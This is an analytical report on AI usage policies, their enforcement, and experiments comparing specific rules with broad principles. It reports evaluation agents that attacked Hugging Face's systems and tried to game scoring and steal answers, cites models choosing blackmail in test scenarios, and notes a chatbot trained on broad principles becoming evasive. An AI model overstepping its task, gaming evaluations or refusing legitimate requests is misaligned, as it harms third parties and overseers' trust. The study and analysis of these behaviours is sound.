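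The requirement for independent limits also has a gap. Anthropic writes that "any operating limits" must be independent of the model, but it neither expressly requires the warehouse to set a speed limit nor says what a safe one would be. A literal reader could conclude that a robot with no speed limit complies. Workplace safety law, which Anthropic says its requirements don't replace, may fill this gap.

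Anthropic excludes household devices that operate within the manufacturer's safety limits, but only if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. A robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies, but an oven doesn't because it can start a fire. A family that lets Claude preheat an oven therefore needs a "qualified individual", presumably any competent adult, who can turn it off.

Meta's Llama 2 licence lists operating heavy machinery among its prohibited uses, whereas Anthropic permits the warehouse robot on conditions that address accidents as well as bad intentions. Anthropic's prohibitions still apply, so fitting a gun to the robot would break the weapons rules however good its emergency stop was. The conditions are looser in one respect than Anthropic's rules on advice and decisions, which require a qualified person to review a recommendation before anyone relies on it. For machines,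 the person only has to be able to step in. This is reasonable given the speed at which machines operate, but it makes the independent limits more important.

### From decisions to actions in OpenAI's policy

OpenAI has made a similar change to its rules. According to OpenAI's text from November 2025, its October 2025 policy prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 replaces "decisions" with "actions", which includes decisions as well as "transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect someone's safety, rights, other important interests or use of essential services.

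The 2025 wording covered decisions, which suited cases like a bank letting a model choose which loan applications to reject. It suited agents less well, because an agent can affect someone's life without deciding anything about them. Suppose a charity uses ChatGPT to fill in and submit clients' applications for housing benefit. The government decides who gets the benefit, but if the agent enters the wrong income, a family may lose its flat. Under the 2025 wording, the charity could argue that no review was needed because it had only automated a form. The new wording covers the submission too, so somebody has to review it.

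OpenAI had already treated some actions as risky in its guidance for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a browser to carry out tasks. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025), OpenAI told users not to make automated decisions in sensitive fields without human involvement. It separately told them not to "automate actions like stock trading or other investment transactions", and mentioned no exception for trades that a person had reviewed. The 2026 policy covers transactions in general but is less strict about trading, because it allows transactions with human review. An investor who approves each trade complies with the 2026 policy, but it is unclear whether she complies with the older guidance, if that still applies.

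OpenAI says in its changelog that it has clarified its requirements for high-stakes uses. That is accurate for loan decisions, but the new wording is closer to an extension for the charity's forms, because it is doubtful that the old rule covered them.

The new wording also applies to people who act only for themselves. A student who lets ChatGPT submit a visa application that she hasn't read has automated a step that affects "a person's rights", even though the rights are her own. Reading it first is good advice, but it would be odd to punish her for not doing so.

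OpenAI doesn't specify what counts as human review. A user might approve every payment separately, or might approve a standing instruction to pay any bill under $200. People already do the second with direct debits, but then nobody checks whether a particular bill is genuine. Anthropic's rules are more precise about the reviewer, who must be qualified and have the authority to change a recommendation. But they exclude "carrying out a decision a person has already made". If an insurance clerk rejects a claim and an agent then closes the wrong customer's file, Anthropic's review requirement probably doesn't apply to the agent's step, while OpenAI's wording does cover it. OpenAI's approach seems better for agents, because an agent can make a mistake when carrying out a correct decision.

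### When the developer runs the agents

All these rules assume that a customer is in charge of the agent, but OpenAI was in charge of the agents that appear to have attacked Hugging Face's real systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

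METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and to a lesser extent to steal the answers. OpenAI had set the agents a test that involved attacking computers, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

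OpenAI's usage policy prohibits the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", which describes this conduct almost exactly. If a customer's agents had done the same, OpenAI could have closed the customer's account. But the policy, like xAI's, binds users and not the developer, so OpenAI didn't violate it and Hugging Face couldn't have relied on it. More detailed prohibitions on hacking wouldn't change whom the policy binds.

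Under ordinary civil law, a developer whose test damages someone else's computers may have to pay compensation if it was careless. Criminal law is harder to apply, because computer crime offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and in such a test there may have been no such person. Both civil and criminal law also apply mainly after the damage has occurred.

Developers' own safety frameworks, in which a company commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and to certain safeguards, apply earlier. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, which shows that a company can restrain itself. But a company can usually rewrite its own framework. Legislation makes that harder to do quietly. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical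 safety incidents to the state. As enacted, however, the bill counts the loss of control of a model as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only breaks into a company's servers would have to qualify under another heading, so the statute, like a usage policy, can miss harms it doesn't list.

Anthropic's requirements for the warehouse would be a better model for rules on developers' tests. Someone with the authority to stop a test would have to be able to see what the agents were doing, and the limits on where the agents could go would have to hold whatever the model produced. OpenAI already accepted the need for such limits, since it had meant to keep its agents isolated. A rule for developers would therefore also have to require someone outside the company to check the isolation before the test began, as a safety inspector might check the robot's speed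 limiter before anyone walked down the aisle.

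## Whether named prohibitions are enforced

Naming a harm doesn't by itself change what a system produces. Somebody also has to train the model to refuse, build a filter, or read what the filter flags and close accounts. When a deployed product does something harmful, there are four possible faults:

- The developer never named the harm.
- The developer named the harm but did not detect the use.
- The developer detected the use but did not act on it.
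- The product itself invited the use.

Rewording a list of prohibited uses helps only when the list did not already name the harm. Tests by outsiders and the developers' own figures give some idea of how often such an omission is the problem.

### Voice-cloning tools

The largest public test of voice cloning covered here is *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. The CCDH used six popular tools to fake eight politicians each reading five false statements, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats. The tools produced a convincing fake in 193 of 240 attempts (80%), although most of the companies had rules against cloning people's voices without consent or making misleading content.

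Of the other 47 results, 22 were poor imitations and 25 were attempts that ElevenLabs blocked. Those 25 were all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians. For the three politicians from the EU, ElevenLabs' tool produced convincing fakes in 14 of 15 attempts. ElevenLabs already prohibited impersonation, so a longer usage policy would not have stopped those 14 fakes, but adding the three politicians to its list of blocked voices would have.

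The failure rate also depends heavily on the choice of test cases. ElevenLabs failed 35% of its tests, but it would have failed none if CCDH had used only the voices of American and British politicians, and nearly all if CCDH had used only those of EU politicians.

Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required users to upload a recording of a set statement before cloning a voice. CCDH's researchers faked the statement with another cloning tool and got convincing results in 99 of 120 attempts. A company's consent check therefore depends on its competitors also preventing cloning without consent.

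Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) tested six products, four of which CCDH had also tested. The researchers used existing audio of one employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required a live recording, which the researchers supplied by playing audio from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which is hard to fake without another cloning service.

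A tick box shows the user the prohibition and does nothing else, so it comes close to testing what naming a harm achieves by itself. It may stop an honest person who hadn't thought about consent, but it won't stop a fraudster. ElevenLabs had described a stricter check, its voice captcha, in 2023, but it evidently didn't cover the tool that Consumer Reports used.

A test with one employee's voice can show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. Newer evidence is scarce. In letters that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) released in April, Senator Margaret Hassan asked ElevenLabs and Lovo about their safeguards. As evidence that such companies could do more, she relied on the Consumer Reports test and on Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, which dates from June 2024. The products may have improved since then.

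### Grok's images

xAI had banned pornographic likenesses for about a year before the Grok scandal, but it had also given its image tool a "spicy mode" for adult content. The main fault was therefore that the product invited the use.

CCDH estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* adds that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The New York Times put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more over nine days.

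CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about a fifth in either direction. Misclassified images could add to the error.

These are counts of sexualised images, not all of which broke xAI's rules. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may show invented adults or the users themselves.

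xAI's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app remained open to everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). After X announced further curbs, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and told Grok that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*.

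The reporters had stated that there was no consent, so Grok didn't have to verify it, but xAI's safeguards still let 82% of the requests through. This case seems best described as "named but not detected", although outsiders can't tell whether a filter missed the requests or flagged them without blocking them. There is also no matching test from December to show whether 82% was an improvement.

### ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers

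ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on 18 August 2026, is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts when their teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk, such as suicide or self-harm. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, had tested these alerts in 2025 and found that they often arrived more than 24 hours late.

For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour and explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

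OpenAI objected that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. It updated its help page to mention the delay only after seeing a draft of the findings. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still produced no timely alerts, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). It didn't say how many, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it.

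The delay can't explain why so few alerts arrived on accounts that testers used for weeks. On one account before the launch, they sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first such prompt. On another account after the launch, 251 such prompts also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject.

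Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are weak evidence for that, and the linking delay could explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts. But parents would reasonably expect more than two alerts from hundreds of alarming messages. The organisation also found that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so a faster system is possible.

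Another test used several accounts registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age in some replies, but OpenAI's system never moved an account to the teenage version.

ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It was less reliable in borderline cases, turning down "I want to kiss you" but playing along as a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?"

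### Threats that OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* explains that they can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI trains the reviewers on its usage policy, so the policy has a practical role.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, based partly on unnamed sources, into how OpenAI handled users whom reviewers had flagged. One user had described gun violence over several days. Employees wanted to alert the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI has since said it would report such an account today.

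The disagreement was about when to call the police, and another prohibition on violence would not have settled it. OpenAI's legal team wanted to give users more privacy, and the company worried that officers arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family.

An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold for reporting users is hard to set. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. A filter catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, which is about 100,000 innocent people, or 111 for each attacker it catches. Reporting everyone it flags would send the police to many innocent people, such as novelists and angry teenagers, but reviewers who dismiss almost every case will sometimes dismiss a real attacker.

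OpenAI now has responses short of calling the police. According to El Destape, ChatGPT will be able to end conversations that show an obsession with violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend accounts if this happens repeatedly.

### What the developers' own figures leave out

OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In its February 2026 report on misuse, it described banning more accounts, including some linked to romance scammers and Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In the same report, OpenAI said ChatGPT had declined to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

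OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from the company to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. The company also made over 200 reports to the authorities about imminent violence in the third quarter. It had previously reported 15 to 30 such cases a year, according to Mint.

None of these figures gives a rate of violation. Suppose a company closes C accounts for fraud in a year. If a share p of the closures is correct and the company catches a share d of all fraudsters, the number of fraudsters is:

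V = pC / d

If a company closes 1,000 accounts for fraud and 90% of the closures are correct, there are 1,800 fraudsters in total if it caught half of them and 18,000 if it caught one in twenty. The company can easily count the closures and can estimate the share that were correct from appeals or a second review, but it can't work out from those accounts what share of all fraudsters it caught. If it closes 2,000 accounts the next year, fraud may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

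OpenAI made over 200 reports to the police in one quarter, at least 25 times the old yearly rate. But the company had changed its procedures in the meantime, so the rise is weak evidence of how many users are violent. The number of reports also depends on which types of case a company refers. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, as Al-Sibai points out in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*.

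The units also differ, so adding the counts together would produce a meaningless total. A network may consist of three accounts or several thousand, and one person may cause many child-safety reports.

OpenAI says that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. That figure can mislead without a comparison to conversations that had no reminder, because many conversations end within five minutes anyway. Common Sense Media saw only two such reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, so even if the reminders work, they may reach few people.

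Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs for better figures, including how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it detected before generating the voice, and how many it detected only afterwards. Suppose the answers were 800 and 200. ElevenLabs could say it stopped 80% of the attempts it knew about, but if another 1,000 went unnoticed, it stopped only 40% of all attempts.

A developer could estimate the real rate of prohibited use by having people check a random sample of conversations or outputs, including ones that no filter had flagged. CCDH was able to do something similar with Grok because the images were public. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so only OpenAI can sample them widely. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week suggests that it could produce comparable figures for prohibited uses. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti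 violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026.

### How much better wording could have prevented

The table assigns each test or case to the kind of failure that fits it best.

| Test or case | Kind of failure | What better wording in the usage policy could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
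| Fakes of politicians' voices, 2024 | Named but not detected | Almost nothing |
| Clones of an employee's voice, 2025 | Named but not detected | Nothing |
| Count of Grok's images, 2025–26 | Invited by the product | Perhaps some bikini edits |
| Reporters' photographs in Grok, 2026 | Named but not detected | Very little |
| Alerts from new teenage accounts, 2026 | Named but not detected | Nothing |
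| Users who said they were 13 on adult accounts, 2026 | Detected but not acted on | Nothing |
| The Tumbler Ridge user | Detected but not acted on | Nothing |

The bikini edits are the most likely example of a gap in the wording. A rule against undressing people might have led xAI's engineers to build a block earlier. But the wording probably did not cause the delay, since xAI built its block within weeks of the scandal.

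Testers usually check for something a company has promised to prevent, so they mostly find broken promises. The table therefore doesn't show that developers rarely leave harms off their lists. A start-up's affectionate AI boyfriend for 14-year-olds, for example, might do real harm without failing any such test. Harms missing from the lists are more likely to come to light through complaints, lawsuits and journalism.

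### Testing before and after a change

Testing whether naming a prohibited use affects enforcement requires sending the same prompts before and after the policy is amended. Common Sense Media came closest to this when it compared ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teenage version. Psychiatrists selected 201 prompts for which a crisis resource was an appropriate response, and testers sent them in both periods from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

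| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Names a hotline, for suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 77% |
| Names a hotline, for substance-use prompts | 4% | 58% |
| Offers any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six replies and could easily be chance. The overall fall in hotline referrals, about 20 replies, is harder to dismiss as chance. But the reviewers judged much of the advice given after the launch clinically sound, and in some areas better than before.

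ChatGPT's replies improved in some respects and worsened in others between the two rounds, although OpenAI announced no change to its usage policy. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the cause could be the new settings for teenagers, a change in the underlying model, or both.

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* notes that OpenAI reported 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That suggests training can make a large difference, but OpenAI chose the test, and the figure doesn't show how common undesired answers still are. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%.

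Testers could run a better test around the next revision of OpenAI's policy, on 20 November 2026, by sending ChatGPT prompts about sextortion and malware before and after that date. The new version names sextortion, or threatening to release someone's sexual images, while the ban on malware is old. Suppose ChatGPT's rate of helping falls from 20% to 12% for sextortion and from 15% to 10% for malware. The five-point fall for malware would suggest that general changes to the product caused about five points of the eight-point fall for sextortion, leaving three for the new wording. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of prompts on each subject, and OpenAI might have trained the model to refuse sextortion requests long before it published the rule.

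Testers also face a legal problem, because trying a prohibited use may itself break the policy. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the US Senate that platforms' terms create "significant legal uncertainty" that could discourage safety research (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, 2025). The Reuters reporters could consent to the use of their own photographs, but CCDH cloned politicians' voices without their permission, which would violate a ban on cloning without consent if the ban were read literally.

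## Experiments comparing specific rules with general principles

Researchers can change a rule's wording in an experiment and hold everything else constant, which they cannot do when testing a live product. This lets them test the main alternative to a longer list, which is to give a model a general principle to apply to unlisted cases. A good rule should cover harms nobody listed, lead different judges to agree on each case, and allow legitimate requests. Most experiments measure only one or two of these qualities.

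### One broad principle instead of many

The most direct comparison is Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). It used a training method in which a model, rather than a person, judges which of two answers better follows a written principle. Researchers use those judgements to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well.

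Kundu and colleagues wanted to discourage five traits in chatbots' responses, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For one preference model, they wrote four specific principles against each trait. For another, they used only a "single" broad principle, which consisted of nine questions about the good of humanity, such as which answer is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Both models learned from the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

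The specific principles did slightly better on the traits they named. The broad ones did poorly on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, favoring the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. Naming a harm therefore seems most useful when its connection to the general principle isn't obvious.

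The broad principles did better on harms that neither set named. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. Another model trained with broad principles, on more varied questions, also beat a preference model trained on people's judgements of harmfulness. The model trained with the specific list was still reasonably good at marking down expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which the list did not name, so a model can apparently generalize from listed items without being instructed to.

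The researchers also found that a chatbot trained on the broad principles alone became evasive, and therefore less helpful, after about 250 training steps. When they added human comparisons of helpfulness to the training, the chatbot was about as helpful as one trained on a more detailed list, and nearly as harmless. The evasive chatbot scored as the safest on an automatic measure of harmfulness, but crowdworkers, who had been told to penalise evasion, rated it worse as training continued. A test that counts only harmful answers will therefore give a good score to a chatbot that refuses everything.

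Kundu and colleagues warn that a broad principle leaves the AI system to decide what is good for humanity, presumably from its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of the experiment, also treats the loss of precise control as a drawback of general principles.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Anthropic, compares training on examples of good behavior alone with training that also gives reasons for it. The study measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose unethical options, such as blackmail, in invented scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, reduced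 it to about 1%, even though these conversations were much less similar to the test scenarios.

This experiment suggests that a model handles new cases better when it learns why an action is wrong, which usage policies rarely explain. However, it didn't compare a list with a principle, and it studied the model's conduct, not its users'.

### Whether judges agree

Models apply broad principles less consistently than specific rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They had five open-weight models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's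 benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85% of them.

That rule closely resembles one of the broad principles in the 2023 experiment. The original principle was used to judge which of two answers better showed a desire solely for humanity's benefit, whereas He and colleagues required every answer to show that desire. A pancake recipe doesn't show it, so the judges had to decide how the rule applied to a recipe. Some of the disagreement probably comes from this change.

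The researchers then rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement. They had one model read each rule in twelve ways, based mostly on legal canons. They scored disagreement from 0 (all twelve readings gave the same verdict) to 1 (the readings split evenly). The table shows two of the rules, tested on 5,000 conversations.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
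|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture", slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

A score of 0.413 is about what we would see if one of the twelve readings differed from the other eleven in every conversation. The first revision turns a duty into a prohibition, which makes the pancake recipe easy to judge because it doesn't promote torture. The second revision's effect is harder to explain because the new wording is hardly more specific than the old, but judges can evidently become more consistent without a longer list.

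However, judges can agree and still be wrong, since judges who approve everything agree perfectly. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

They also found that models usually read rules broadly by default. The models' verdicts differed most from those that restrictive readings would give, such as the canon that a court shouldn't supply what a text omits, which is close to the closed-world assumption. A customer who takes a list of prohibited uses as complete may therefore find that an automated judge applies it to unlisted uses. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) adds that models' verdicts, much like people's, depend on a rule's purpose as well as its text, so Fuller's truck might be a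 hard case for a model too.

How consistently models apply criteria also depends on the language the criteria are written in, which matters to a company with customers in many countries. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) gave models 12 criteria, in Korean and in English, for judging support conversations, including some from a collection about emotional support. Agreement between models from different companies was 0.745 with the English criteria and 0.687 with the Korean ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The study used no human verdicts, so it can't show which language produced better decisions.

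### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then decide whether the content breaks the policy. When the policy changes, a developer only has to edit the text. Older filters learn from thousands of labelled examples and are not given the policy, so they have to be retrained. OpenAI recommends the newer models for emerging harms, but says that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

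A written policy can help a great deal in detecting the harms it names. *RealHarm* (2025) tested moderation tools on conversations from real failures of AI products, 68 of them harmful. OpenAI's standard moderation tool caught 8 and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o, working from a written list of the harms in the study, caught 61 and raised 5 false alarms. Another tool, LLMGuard, caught 52 but raised 35. The comparison favours GPT-4o because its list included harms such as damage to a company's brand, which ordinary moderation tools aren't built to find. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of naming a harm than for the value of a general principle.

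Filters that receive a policy don't always follow it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule. If the policy prohibits only what it lists, those conversations are now allowed. The general model Qwen3-4B gave the new correct verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from about 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules, although the order shouldn't affect the verdict.

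The deletion test resembles a developer removing a prohibition from its list rather than adding one. If a developer removed its ban on sports betting, a filter like DynaGuard might continue to block questions about odds. The researchers count that as an error because they treat the list as complete. If the list isn't meant to name every prohibited use, the filter could sometimes be right, for instance if the deleted rule was only an example of a wider prohibition that remained.

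Specific rules can also block legitimate uses. Google's filter ShieldGemma has a policy that prohibits hate speech, including racial slurs, but permits positive references to a protected group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how filters treat reclaimed slurs, identifies this as a source of ambiguity. A poet who proudly uses a slur for her own group fits both the prohibition and the exception. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 filters and found that newer models in a series covered more kinds of risk but weren't necessarily better on common ones.

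### How a broader rule can help and hurt

An example with invented numbers shows how the three outcomes can conflict. A company receives 1,000 requests. Sixty involve deceptions on its list, such as phishing, 40 involve deceptions not on the list, and 900 are legitimate. Two reviewers judge every request, first under the list and then under the broad rule "do not help anyone mislead other people". The company follows the first reviewer's verdict on whether to refuse.

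| Outcome | Named list | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted deceptions caught, out of 40 | 4 | 30 |
| Requests on which the reviewers disagree, out of 1,000 | 20 | 110 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 900 | 9 | 63 |

The broad rule catches 26 more unlisted deceptions but also refuses 54 more legitimate requests, perhaps from magicians, novelists and people planning surprise parties. That is about two wrongful refusals for each extra deception caught, which may be acceptable if the deceptions would empty people's bank accounts, but not if they would only exaggerate a CV.

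The trade-off also depends on how common the unlisted harm is. Suppose only 4 of the 1,000 requests are unlisted deceptions, 936 are legitimate, and the error rates stay the same. The broad rule then blocks 2.6 more deceptions on average, but also about 56 more legitimate requests, or more than 20 for each extra deception. Most users aren't trying to do harm, so this second case is probably more realistic.

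The broad rule could perform better if the company added exceptions for fiction and disclosed tricks, or gave reviewers examples of permitted requests.

### What changes when people have to follow the rules

A model that judges requests can reread the whole policy each time, so a hundred items may add little more than some computing time. A person who has to follow the policy may read it once or not at all. A short principle is easier to remember, but a customer planning a product also needs to predict whether it will be allowed. If five models disagree about a principle in most conversations, she can't reliably predict the decision by reading the principle herself. Experiments in which only models read the rules don't test Kaplow's point that people follow a rule more readily when they can easily apply it.

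People also change their behaviour to get round a rule, but the conversations in these datasets are fixed. Experiments with such datasets therefore probably understate how useful general wording is against determined abusers.

Wrongly suspending an account can also do more harm than wrongly refusing a request. If a filter refuses a novelist's request, she can rephrase it, but if the company suspends her account, she may lose access to months of work. A developer could reasonably apply a broad principle when deciding what its model will answer and rely mainly on named prohibitions when closing accounts. It would still need a catch-all rule for serious harms that its list doesn't name.

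OpenAI already adjusts its filters in this way to some extent. It says it often starts with stricter policies when it releases a model and changes them as it learns more about the risks. But the policies its filters apply may differ from the one it publishes for customers, so a change to one may not change the other.

### How to test an amendment

None of these experiments compares a real usage policy before and after an amendment. A direct test could have several models and some trained human reviewers judge the same cases under Anthropic's policies of June 2024 and November 2026. The cases would need to include harms that only the newer policy names, harms that neither policy names, and legitimate requests that resemble those harms.

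Some parts of this test already exist. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter whose operator can narrow, expand or add rules without retraining it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains filters on one policy and tests them on others with different categories of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses images that one policy allows and another prohibits, and gives credit only if the filter judges the image correctly under both. A filter that gives each image the same verdict under both policies would get half of the individual judgements right but none of the pairs.

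Researchers could find difficult cases by looking for ones on which models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios. Violations of model specifications were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly.

The test would also need a dummy amendment of the same length on an unrelated subject, because a filter may become stricter just from being given more prohibitions. Suppose judges prohibit 60% of the newly named harms under the old policy, 68% after the dummy amendment and 90% after the real one. The real amendment raised the figure by 30 points, but only 22 of those points can be attributed to its content.

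Testing policies on real harms is also difficult because a model trained on news of a scandal may condemn the use regardless of the policy. Researchers could avoid this by inventing products and harms. They could also give one group of customers the old policy and another the new one, then ask which products each group would build. If the new wording deterred people from building harmful products but not similar harmless ones, it would have an effect that a better filter alone can't.
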